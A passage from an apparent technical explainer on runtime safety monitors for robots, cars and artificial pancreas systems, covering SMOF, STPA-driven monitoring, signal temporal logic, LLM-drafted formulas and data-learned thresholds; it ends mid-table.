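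The invariant and the margin divide the robot's possible states into three kinds. In a *catastrophic state*, the robot violates the invariant, and SMOF assumes that the damage is immediate and irreversible. A *warning state* is one step away from a catastrophic state. All other states are *safe*, and the monitor does not intervene in them.

In warning states the monitor applies *interventions*, which are either actions that change something, such as braking, or inhibitions that prevent a change, such as locking the wheels of a stationary robot. Each intervention has preconditions. For example, braking is sure to work only if the robot has just crossed the threshold. If it crossed some time ago, its speed may already be too close to the limit for the brakes to act in time.

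Machin and colleagues apply this to a factory robot with an arm on a mobile base. The base's distance sensor protects people from the base but not from an arm extending beyond it. The invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the base when the base moves faster than a set limit. Three speed ranges and two arm positions make six states, and the monitor can brake the base or lock a folded arm in place.

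| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | No intervention | No intervention |
| Within the margin | Lock the arm | Brake |
| Above the limit | Lock the arm | Catastrophic state, which the other rules make unreachable |

The arm lock preserves permissiveness, the degree to which a monitor leaves the system free to do its useful work. A monitor could also prevent the catastrophic state by braking whenever the speed enters the margin, whatever the position of the arm, but then the robot could never drive fast, even with its arm folded. By default, SMOF requires that the robot can still get from any non-catastrophic state to any other, so it rejects this solution. Engineers can instead require only that the robot can reach every non-catastrophic state from its starting state.

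NuSMV, a model checker, tests both safety and permissiveness. It explores every state a model can reach and either confirms a property or returns a path that violates it. In the interactive mode, NuSMV returns a path to the catastrophic state, and the engineer picks a warning state on that path. The tool lists the interventions that would block the path, the engineer chooses one, and the tool checks for any loss of permissiveness. For the robot arm, three rounds blocked every path to the catastrophic state.

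The program can also search for rules automatically. In each of the arm's three warning states, the monitor can apply either of two interventions, both or neither, which gives 4³ = 64 possible sets of rules. The program searches these as a tree and discards a branch as soon as it fails a check. It found three solutions, and Machin and colleagues chose the least restrictive, shown in the table.

SMOF handles each invariant separately to keep the models small, so engineers have to check afterwards that the rules don't conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that has one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both rules would trigger at the same time. SMOF merges the models and uses NuSMV to look for such conflicts.

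Two assumptions limit what these proofs can guarantee for a learned component. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect. They also assume that a quantity such as speed moves through neighbouring ranges without skipping any, so the robot always passes through a warning state before a dangerous one. This is true of speed but may not be true of a distance supplied by a neural network. If the network misses a person for a second and then detects them, the distance jumps, much as it did with the parked van in the braking example.

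### When the search finds no acceptable rule

Masson studied six invariants in detail, four for an airport robot and two for the factory robot, which the German company KUKA built. For four of the six, the first search found no acceptable set of rules.

By then the hazard analysis had ruled out monitoring for many of the dangers. For the KUKA robot, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) report 100 HAZOP rows with some severity and 13 invariants in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*. According to Masson, the monitor could handle seven of those invariants. The airport robot, from the French company Sterela, measures the brightness of runway lights at night. Its analysis covered 1,623 deviations, of which only 97 had any severity. Those 97 led to ten hazards, four of which suited a monitor. Operating rules cover five of the other six. For example, the control tower has to confirm that nothing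 else is using the runway.

When a monitor cannot enforce an invariant, engineers can give it another way to intervene. The KUKA robot carries open boxes in its gripper, and parts can fall out if it tilts a box too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop an already tilted gripper from closing on a box. The engineers first weakened the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area, because parts dropped inside that area would fall from a low height. In an alternative design, they let the monitor lock the gripper open, and the search then found rules that satisfied the original invariant.

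The airport robot needed both a new response and a new sensor. Its light meter sticks out on the right-hand side and passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps, so the robot must come very close to lamps but not to people. Its two lidars near the ground could not distinguish lamps from people. The engineers added a third lidar at the height of the light meter. If the lower lidars detect an object and the upper one doesn't, the object must be low enough to pass under the meter. The robot can therefore check an object's height instead of having to determine whether it is a person, which is difficult.

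Even so, the search failed when the monitor could only bring the robot to a full stop, because the robot would have stopped at every lamp. After several rounds of discussion with Sterela, the researchers added a response that blocks right turns. The search then found a solution in which the monitor stops the robot for tall objects and prevents it from turning towards low ones. The model assumes that low objects never move, which is true of lamps but not of a person lying on the ground. Masson's thesis opens with a 2016 accident in which a security robot failed to detect a toddler who had fallen over and drove into him.

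This first model allowed only one obstacle at a time. A more realistic model, with several obstacles, had 94 warning states instead of 16. With two interventions, that makes 4⁹⁴ possible sets of rules. The thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time, and the fast one ended after four minutes without a solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, following the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and permissive. For a problem of this size, the model checker is more useful for checking rules than for finding them.

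Engineers can also accept a loss of permissiveness. Near a prohibited zone, the airport robot's only response is a full stop. SMOF rejected this by default, because a robot that has stopped at the edge of the zone can't drive away. The researchers switched to a weaker permissiveness requirement and accepted that somebody would have to fetch the robot. The effects of such a concession are easy to work out in a small model, but Masson warns that this is hard in a large one.

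The riskiest remedy is to add an assumption. The KUKA robot can also carry boxes on its base, and they may slide off if it drives too fast. The monitor can brake, but it can't control whether a box is there. The only safe rule therefore kept the robot slow even when it was empty. Machin and colleagues added the assumption that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the base, and the search then returned 32 solutions. The researchers acknowledge that none of these covers a worker who ignores the regulations and puts a box on the robot by hand.

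LAAS-CNRS attributes many of the failed searches to the very demanding default permissiveness requirement. A later version lets engineers list the functions the robot needs, and *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* reports that this makes more solutions available. Masson also added a tool that diagnoses why a safe set of rules is too restrictive and another that suggests new interventions. But nobody has automated the step from a hazard to an invariant, and Masson says this still depends on the engineer's expertise.

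Some newer work gives part of this job to a language model. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the model checks each robot command for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at the task, environment and user levels. Commands that pass receive "safety contracts" for a runtime monitor to use.

LAAS-CNRS has applied SMOF to a third robot, a livestock feeder from the agricultural manufacturer Kuhn, but its summary gives no results. The evidence from the other two robots consists mainly of checks on models. It shows that the rules follow from the invariants, but not how often the monitors would prevent an accident on a runway or a factory floor.

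### Deciding where to monitor

SMOF assigns responses to states of the robot as a whole. In a car, the same hazard can begin in a sensor, a controller or the wiring between them, and which of these the monitor checks affects how early it can detect the problem. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) uses STPA to decide what to monitor, where and in which context.

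The analysis starts from unsafe control actions and uses scenarios to explain how each could occur. Each scenario includes its context: the relevant variables, the assumptions about them and the conditions that should hold. Context matters because braking that begins in time on a dry road may begin too late on snow. The cause in each scenario determines the type of monitor. Data monitors check a controller's inputs and outputs, network monitors check the messages between parts, and functional monitors check whether a controller behaves as it should.

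The researchers tried this on a simulated emergency braking system that first warns the driver, then brakes partially at two levels, and finally brakes fully. The brake controller reports its level to a separate speed controller, which should release the throttle whenever the level is above zero. In one unsafe scenario, the speed controller keeps accelerating while the car brakes. The analysis found three possible causes, and each led to a rule in a different place.

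| Cause | Monitor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed controller ignores the reported braking level | Functional, at the speed controller | If the level is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle must be released |
| Report arrives late | Network | The time between two messages must stay below a limit |
| Brake controller brakes but reports level zero | Functional, at the brake controller | If deceleration exceeds a set value, the level must not be zero |

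The researchers then injected faults to create these scenarios. In the first experiment, they corrupted the reported braking level. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after four seconds it was 1.9 m from the obstacle, less than the safe minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before that. The other two monitors detected nothing, because the speed controller responded correctly to the corrupted level and the messages arrived on time.

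In the second experiment, a malicious device sent extra messages over the car's data network, which delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the brake controller. The network monitor detected the problem first. A functional monitor at the brake controller detected it later by checking the rule that the car must be slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop.

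That last rule is much like the braking rule in the earlier example. Rules of this kind cover many causes, including some that nobody listed, but they fire only after the danger has developed. A rule tied to one cause fires earlier but misses the others, so a car needs both kinds. The experiments are a modest test of the method because they cover only two simulated scenarios, with faults that came from the same analysis as the rules. They also measured only detection, not whether a response would have kept the car at a safe distance or how often the monitors would raise false alarms.

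### Choosing a response

Masson says that most monitors for autonomous robots can do little more than shut the machine down, and cites research showing that a shutdown can make an injury worse. Most accidents between people and robots in that research involved a robot crushing a person against an object, and the person stays trapped if the robot stops. Stopping can also create a new hazard for other people, for instance when the airport robot stops on a runway that a plane needs for an emergency landing. A helicopter can hover, but it can't be safely shut down in mid-air.

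Some designs first try a soft stop, which the main controller carries out, then a hard stop if the system has not reached a safe state. The soft stop is gentler, but it isn't available if the main controller has failed. Trying it also takes time, so designers have to allow for both stops in the safety margin.

A monitor can instead degrade the system, which preserves more of its usefulness, for example by slowing it down or keeping it further from obstacles when a distance sensor fails. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for robots that work alongside people, slows the robot in a warning state, triggers a protective stop in a dangerous state, and triggers an emergency stop in an emergency state. Computer-checked proofs establish, for representative examples of the three states, that each response is the least restrictive one the safety policy permits. The proofs cannot establish that a sensor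 has classified a real situation correctly.

Degrading the system's behaviour can create new hazards. A car that slows to 44 km/h because of poor visibility may be safe in a city but could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Blocking the airport robot's right turns protects the lamps but removes one way of steering around other obstacles. A reduced speed may still be too fast if the situation gets worse, so the monitor needs a stronger response available and enough time to use it.

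Switching to a backup suits systems that can't simply shut down. For helicopters, Masson describes a library of emergency trajectories that engineers compute in advance. The monitor picks one in flight, so engineers don't have to certify the whole route planner. But they still have to certify whatever flies the trajectory, which can rule a backup out. Sterela first planned to have the airport robot drive itself off the runway in an emergency. That would have meant certifying its navigation, battery, sensors and motors, and the battery charge could not be measured precisely. The researchers proposed that the robot reliably report its position instead, so that the operator could fetch it. The resulting rule is that the robot stops as soon as it loses communication.

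A backup also needs a rule for switching back. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a generated safety controller for factory robots that can, in certain circumstances, return the process to a state from which it can resume its original task. To avoid flipping back and forth, like the noisy decision in the mammography robot, the monitor should return control only after its readings have stayed normal for a set time, although this lengthens the interruption.

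Alerting a person interferes least with the system but takes the most time. Suppose the driver in the braking example needs 1.5 s to react to an alert. With the system's own 0.3 s, the car covers 25 m before it starts to slow down and another 14 m while braking. With the 5 m margin, the alert has to sound at about 44 m. In a city, a car is often that close to someone the driver has already seen, and a driver who hears many needless alerts may start to ignore them.

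The monitor can combine an alert with braking, as long as the braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. The car takes 1.5 seconds to travel from 44 m to 23 m, which is the time the driver needs to react. If the driver hasn't braked by 23 m, the monitor applies the brakes.

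## Writing the rule in a formal language

The braking example ended with a rule in plain English: if the driver hasn't braked by 23 m, the monitor applies the brakes. To implement it, a programmer would have to guess whether a light touch on the pedal counts as braking, whether the monitor should act if the driver brakes at 30 m and lets go at 25 m, and whether a single lidar reading of 22.9 m is enough to trigger it.

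In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) give a similar example for a pedestrian detector. The rule "Detect pedestrians reliably" specifies no distance, time or level of confidence, so nobody can tell when the detector has broken it. In their precise version, whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 s. They write this in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. An STL formula has only one meaning, so two programs that check it correctly will give the same result on the same recording.

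### Always, eventually and implies

STL extends linear temporal logic (LTL), an older language that describes the order of events but has no clock times or measured values. The smallest part of an STL formula compares a quantity with a number, such as d > 23 for a distance in metres. "And", "or" and "not" combine these comparisons, but rules rely mainly on four other operators.

| Operator | Example | Holds when |
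|---|---|---|
| Always (G, for "globally") | G[0,5](d > 23) | The distance exceeds 23 m at every moment of the next 5 s |
| Eventually within (F, for "finally") | F[0,0.3](a > 6) | The deceleration exceeds 6 m/s² at least once in the next 0.3 s |
| Implies (→) | d < 23 → a > 6 | The distance is at least 23 m, or the deceleration exceeds 6 m/s², or both |
| Until (U) | locked U[0,60] ready | The X-ray stays locked until the patient is ready, which happens within 60 s |

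An "always" without an interval applies to the whole run. On a dry road, the earlier braking rule becomes

G(d − (0.3v + v²/14) > 5)

where the inner bracket is the stopping distance at speed v and 5 m is the safety margin.

STL can also give a number, the *robustness value*, which is positive when a rule holds and negative when it doesn't. Its size shows how far the rule is from switching between the two. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes how to compute it. For a comparison such as x > c, the value is x − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. "C implies R" means "not C, or R", so its value is the larger of R's value and the negative of C's value.

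For the braking rule at 50 km/h, with an object 30 m ahead, the robustness is 30 − 18 − 5 = 7 m, so the car can get 7 m closer before the rule fires. The driver's alert comes at 44 m, where the robustness is 21 m, so one formula can control both the alert and the brakes.

### One formula by hand

Suppose the team adds a rule to check that the brakes actually respond. Whenever the distance falls below 23 m, the deceleration must exceed 6 m/s² within 0.3 s:

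G(d < 23 → F[0,0.3](a > 6))

The table gives its values for a short, invented recording sampled every 0.1 s. The fourth column is the value of "not d < 23", which is d − 23. The fifth is the largest value of a − 6 over the next 0.3 s, and the last is the larger of the two.

| Time (s) | d (m) | a (m/s²) | d − 23 | Best a − 6 in the next 0.3 s | Robustness of the implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
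| 0.0 | 25.2 | 0 | 2.2 | −4 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 23.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 22.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 21.0 | 2 | −2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 19.6 | 5 | −3.4 | Window incomplete | – |
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 7 | −4.7 | Window incomplete | – |
| 0.6 | 17.0 | 7 | −6.0 | Window incomplete | – |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, which is 0.8 at 0.1 s, so the rule holds with a robustness of 0.8. If the car had been more than 0.8 m closer at that moment, the 0.3 s window would have started then, and the rule would have been broken because the brakes had reached only 5 m/s² by 0.4 s. If the brakes had been slower and reached only 5.5 m/s² at 0.5 s, the value in the 0.2 s row would be −0.5 and the rule would also be broken.

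The 0.8 is in metres and the −0.5 is in metres per second squared. The arithmetic ignores units, so the result can be misleading. In Yang and Wang's formula, the confidence part can never exceed 0.2, because confidence is at most 1, while the distance part can easily reach 20. Engineers who want to compare robustness values should first scale each quantity, for instance by dividing it by its typical measurement error.

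The last three rows are incomplete because their windows run past the end of the recording. A monitor in a moving car always has this problem because it can't read future values. Yamaguchi and colleagues solve it by rewriting the formula in terms of the past, which they call *pastification*. The monitor checks whether the distance was below 23 m exactly 0.3 s ago and, if so, whether the deceleration has exceeded 6 m/s² since then. The verdict is the same but comes 0.3 s later, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m in that time. If the response to a broken rule also has to prevent a collision, the safety margin must include that distance.

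Every "eventually" in the rule needs a deadline. A monitor could never detect a violation of "the car eventually brakes", because the car might still brake later.

### From template to running code

Yang and Wang's framework, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), provides two templates so that engineers don't have to write rules from scratch. The first, *timely response*, requires that if C holds, then R holds within a time Δt.

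G(C → F[0,Δt] R)

The brake check above has this form. The second template, *sustained confidence*, covers an object inside a region Q, such as the road up to 30 m ahead. The detector's confidence must be at least γ in a share ρ of the frames in a window of τ seconds:

G(inQ → Prop_ρ,W(conf ≥ γ))

W is the number of frames in the window, which is τ times the frame rate, rounded up. At 20 frames a second, a one-second window holds 20 frames, and a 90% rule requires at least 18 of them to be good. A rule written with a plain "always" would fire at a single weak frame.

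The proportion operator is not part of standard STL, so FAME implements it with a counter and a *ring buffer*, a fixed number of memory slots in which each new entry overwrites the oldest. When a frame arrives, the monitor adds one to the count if the new frame is good and subtracts one if the overwritten frame was good, so the work per frame and the memory use stay the same however long the car drives.

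For the standard operators, FAME generates code with RTAMT, the open library that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe. Each operator with a time limit gets a buffer as long as its window. At 20 samples a second, the 0.3 s brake check needs seven slots, and a half-hour window needs about 36,000. The outer "always" needs no buffer, because the monitor checks each moment as it comes. To find the largest value in a window efficiently, a program can discard any older value that is smaller than the newest one, since the older value will leave the window first and can never be the largest.

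FAME generates a C or C++ library and a module for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The module publishes a violation flag and the robustness value. Yang and Wang check the generated code by comparing its verdicts with an offline evaluation of the same formula. In their experiment, the monitor used under 1 MB of memory and less than 0.1% as much processor time as the neural network.

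STL is awkward for some rules, such as those about averages. *Simplex Architecture Meets RTLola* (Finkbeiner, Schmidt and Schwenger) proposes a language that works on streams of values and can average them over a window, for instance to follow a patient's glucose trend in an artificial pancreas. Static analysis determines how much memory the monitor needs before it is deployed, which is essential in an implant.

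### What the FAME experiment measured

Yang and Wang used the CARLA driving simulator to test a sustained-confidence rule on YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects in camera images. While an object that the network classified as a pedestrian was within 30 m ahead, the confidence had to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 nominal scenarios with clear visibility and normal traffic, and 100 challenging scenarios that varied the rain, fog and angle of the sun and used street furniture to partly hide pedestrians.

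The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 nominal runs, although the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. In the challenging runs, the network broke the requirement 31 times and never signalled an error. The monitor detected 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. In one of them, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. Because the monitor tracks objects over time, it fired when the pedestrian disappeared without leaving the area.

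The 93.5% is weaker evidence than it appears. Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the network's output broke the STL rule, the same rule the monitor checks, so a correctly programmed monitor should catch almost all such failures. The figure does not measure how well the monitor catches dangerous errors that the rule doesn't cover, such as a person reported in the wrong position. Yang and Wang also counted the three weak frames behind the mailbox as a safety failure, although the pedestrian was on the pavement and the network never fully lost them. They report false alarms only for the nominal runs, where false alarms are least likely, and they did not test whether a fallback would have stopped the car in time.

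In the two misses, the network labelled a pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applies only to objects that the network classifies as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. It is unclear why these cases counted as failures, since they don't break the rule as written. Presumably the count used the simulator's record of where the pedestrians were. A monitor with this rule would also have raised no alarm in Tempe, where the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

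Yang and Wang propose to close the gap with a further rule:

G(is_ped_truth → ¬is_statue_AI)

The rule "if an object is a pedestrian, the network must not label it a statue" depends on the object's true class. The simulator has this for every object, but a car on the road does not, and a monitor that could determine it would make the network unnecessary. The formula is still useful offline for scoring hand-labelled recordings. On the road, the rule needs an observable substitute for the true class, such as requiring that anything labelled "statue" does not move, which lidar can check. This would catch the error for a person walking but not for a person standing at the kerb.

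### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The statue cases are an instance of a general weakness of "implies". Yang and Wang's first formula reads

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0,0.1](conf > 0.8))

where ∧ means "and". If the network detects no pedestrian, the part before the arrow is false and the implication is true. A detector that never reports anybody satisfies this rule perfectly, and so does one whose camera still has its lens cap on.

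*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes a check for this problem, called *antecedent failure*. For each rule of the form "if C, then R", a program tests whether C was false throughout the recording. If it was, the rule holds *vacuously*, and the recording is no evidence that the system works.

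RTAMT can measure the same thing quantitatively. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one recording, the request never rises above 2. The ordinary robustness is +1, which looks like a comfortable pass. If RTAMT treats the request as a fixed input, the robustness becomes infinite, because no change in the system's output could break the rule.

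These checks work well on test recordings, where engineers know whether a pedestrian was present. In operation, the detector may report nothing because the road is empty or because it missed something. The condition before the arrow should therefore come from something other than the learned component. For example, whenever lidar finds an object in the car's path within 30 m, the network must report some object there within 0.2 s. This rule catches a missed pedestrian but not the statue, because the network did report an object. It will also fire for things the network has no label for, such as a fallen branch.

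Some formulas are true whatever the system does. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100))

The formula holds if the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, because the implication is true at that moment, so a parked car satisfies it. It also holds if the speed stays above 100 throughout. The correct version, F[0,30] G[0,20](v > 100), has no implication.

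Software can find many such mistakes before anyone runs the system. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 formulas that 30 people, most of them with little experience of requirements, had made with a graphical tool. One check took 11 hours, which is tolerable at design time. Five formulas were always true or impossible to satisfy, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part with no effect. The other 68 passed, but they could still have stated something their writers didn't mean. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that there is no further safeguard in that case, because the tool will apply the formula as written.

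Human review is also unreliable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of STL constraints would guarantee that a team won a simulated game of capture the flag. Only 45% of their answers were right. Participants tended to accept faulty constraints, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly, and replacing the symbols with English text made no significant difference. Few of the participants were experts, and results from a game may not carry over to a braking system, but the bias towards approval is worrying in a safety review.

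### Drafting rules with a language model

The engineers who know the hazards often don't know temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements into it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general-purpose models from 2025 on 15 real software requirements. Each model translated each requirement five times, which produced 450 formulas. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

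The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. Another 23 formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement, which is the worst kind of error for a monitor. One requirement permitted manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of attempts to formalize it were correct. The models typically wrote "if neither condition applies, override is permitted", which doesn't restrict override when one of them does apply. The correct rule is "if either condition applies, override is not permitted". For a factory robot, the same mistake would turn "the robot may move except when someone is in the cell" into a rule that still holds when the robot moves with someone in the cell.

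Other studies have found similar errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that in aerospace requirements, models translated "unless" as "not" when it meant "until something happens". *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often write valid formulas with signal names that don't match the system or don't exist. On that paper's benchmark, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got only 14.7% of its formulas right, even with five examples to follow. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell more consistently as formulas grew more complex than as the text grew longer.

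A promising remedy is to translate each formula back into English and let the person who wrote the requirement correct it. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tried this with seven models on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. In one example, a blind had to remain closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote F[0,300], which translated back into English as the blind being closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". After a one-sentence correction, the model changed F to G. In another, a model read 15 minutes as 15 seconds and dropped three of four conditions.

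The best models got about 89% of formulas right in one attempt and about 99% with feedback. Accuracy was 10 to 26 percentage points lower when a model was told only that its formula was wrong and asked to try again. The smallest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%. In this test, another language model simulated the user. Experts then audited 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct. In a smaller study with real users, people accepted 92.5% to 100% of the formulas from the four strongest models. All seven models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the 89% limit on first attempts may not apply to other models.

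These results may not conflict with those of Siu and colleagues, whose participants did no better with English text, because the two tasks were different. Ye and Yin's users had to recognise whether a sentence matched what they wanted, while Siu's participants had to work out whether a set of rules was sufficient. Translating a formula back into English can confirm that it matches the engineer's intention, but engineers still need the hazard analysis to determine whether that intention would keep anyone safe.

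In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that nobody should trust a language model's formulas without checking them, and that generating and enforcing the monitor must remain formal. In practice, a language model may draft the rule, and conventional tools and people then check it. Each of the errors above needs a different check.

| Error in the draft | Check |
|---|---|
| Invented signal name or wrong unit | Compare the formula with a list of the system's signals and their units |
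| Formula always true, or a part with no effect | Run a satisfiability checker, as Dokhanchi and colleagues do |
| "At some point" in place of "throughout", or a missing condition | Translate the formula back and show it to the requirement's author |
| Implication the wrong way round | Run the formula on a recording that should break it |

Running the formula on recordings is the most direct check, because it tests what the formula does. *ClarifySTL* (2026) generates artificial recordings from a reference formula, runs both the reference and the draft on them, and counts how often the verdicts agree. A team with no reference formula can label a few dozen recordings by hand as acceptable or unacceptable. Recordings with values close to the thresholds are the most useful, since two different formulas often agree on the rest. For the brake check, the set should include a recording of the slow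 brakes that reach only 5.5 m/s², which must break the rule. It should also include a drive in which the car never comes within 23 m of anything, which the tool should report as vacuous.

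## Setting thresholds and time windows

Engineers can compute the threshold of a braking rule from the car's speed, reaction time and deceleration. Many hazards have no such formula. For example, nobody can calculate from first principles how much insulin must remain in a particular person's body before it is safe to reduce the dose. In such cases, engineers have to use data to set both the threshold and how long a condition must last before the monitor acts.

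A well-documented medical example is the artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures blood glucose every five minutes, a controller calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes the development of a monitor for this device, from hazard analysis to simulated tests.

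### From two accidents to twelve rules

The analysis begins with two accidents and the hazard that leads to each. Too much insulin from the pump can make glucose fall too low, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little can leave glucose too high, which damages tissue, including the retina, and can kill in extreme cases.

As in STPA, the researchers then looked for commands that are unsafe in a particular context. They described the context with blood glucose, *insulin on board* (insulin already delivered that is still active in the body) and the rate of change of each. The controller can increase, decrease, maintain or stop insulin delivery. The researchers listed the combinations of context and command and kept those that could lead to a hazard. This gave twelve rules, seven against too little insulin and five against too much. Here are four of them in words.

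| Context | What the rule requires | Hazard it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose above target and rising, insulin on board low and falling | Do not decrease insulin | Too little insulin |
| Glucose above target, insulin on board low | Do not stop insulin | Too little insulin |
| Glucose below target and falling, insulin on board high and rising | Do not increase insulin | Too much insulin |
| Glucose very low | Stop insulin | Too much insulin |

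In signal temporal logic, the first of these is

G((BG > BGT ∧ BG′ > 0 ∧ IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁) → ¬decrease)

where BG is blood glucose, BGT its target, IOB the insulin on board, and a prime marks a rate of change. Insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so a high glucose reading does not by itself make a smaller dose dangerous. If plenty of insulin is already at work, glucose will come down anyway, and a further full dose could push it too low. The threshold β₁ separates these two situations, and the hazard analysis does not supply its value.

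### Learning a threshold from injected faults

To learn β₁, the researchers needed recordings in which a wrong command had led to a hazard. Nobody can produce these safely with real patients, so they injected faults in simulation. Their software temporarily set variables inside the controller to zero or to their highest or lowest permitted value, froze them, or added or subtracted an error.

The experiments paired two controllers with two simulators. OpenAPS, an open-source controller, ran with the Glucosym simulator, and a basal-bolus controller ran with the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for tests before clinical trials. Each simulator supplied ten patient profiles. Each run started from one of seven glucose levels and covered about 12 hours, as if the patient had gone to sleep after dinner. There were 882 fault injections per patient, for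 a total of 17,640 runs.

The researchers labelled an hour of readings as hazardous when a standard risk index crossed a high-risk limit and was still rising. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and grows as glucose moves away from that level in either direction. By its formula, a steady reading reaches the limit at about 77 mg/dL for low glucose and about 187 mg/dL for high glucose. The monitor can't use this label as its rule because the hazard has already begun by the time the index crosses the limit.

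On the Glucosym simulator, 33.9% of the faults led to a hazard, on average about three hours after the fault began. The share ranged from 6.7% for one patient to 92.4% for another. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard came before the fault, so the controller had reached a hazardous state without one.

Learning the threshold means fitting it to the hazardous recordings. In an invented example, the controller wrongly cut the dose in three recordings, when the insulin on board was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 units. With β₁ at 1.2, the monitor would miss the third case. With β₁ at 5, it would catch all three, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the controller correctly cut the dose with 3 or 4 units still active. The threshold has to be *tight*, meaning close to the hazardous cases while still catching all of them, so the best value here is just above 1.5.

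For each recording, let r = β₁ − IOB, the robustness of the condition IOB < β₁. It is negative when the rule misses the case. A common way to fit a parameter is to minimise the average of r², but this treats a miss by 0.3 and an excess of 0.3 as equally bad. In the example it would set β₁ at 1.1, the average of the three values, and miss the third case. Zhou and colleagues required r to be at least zero and minimised the average of a lopsided function:

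loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

| r | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| loss(r) | 5.37 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

The first term grows very quickly when r is negative, so the function penalizes missed hazardous cases heavily. The second term grows steadily when r is positive, which keeps the threshold from moving too far from the cases. The minimum is at about r = 0.5, slightly on the safe side. For the three invented cases, the function puts β₁ at about 1.6, which covers them all. The gap of 0.5 comes from the formula and is the same number whatever the units. It is negligible for glucose in mg/dL but may not be for insulin on board, so engineers who use the method should check how they scale each quantity.

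An older method, TeLEx, also penalises the two sides differently, but its thresholds were looser and it sometimes found no solution.

### What the monitor caught and what it prevented

The researchers measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of hazards that the monitor caught. An alarm counted as right if a hazard followed within a set time.

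| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Twelve rules, thresholds not learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Prediction from a physiological model | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Rules from medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The guideline monitor raised the alarm when glucose left the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, changed too fast or stayed extreme for too long. Its score of 0.41 is suspiciously low, because it reflects false alarms on 99% of the harmless samples. When Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the comparison in an extended study, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the same kind of monitor scored 0.75 on that simulator. The scores for the learned thresholds barely changed, at 0.96 and 0.97. It is therefore fairer to compare the learned thresholds with the same twelve rules before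 learning, which isolates what the thresholds contribute.

A good F1 score does not guarantee that a monitor prevents harm. The researchers reran the simulations with four monitors connected to the pump. For all four, the pump stopped if the monitor predicted too much insulin and gave a fixed maximum dose if it predicted too little.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
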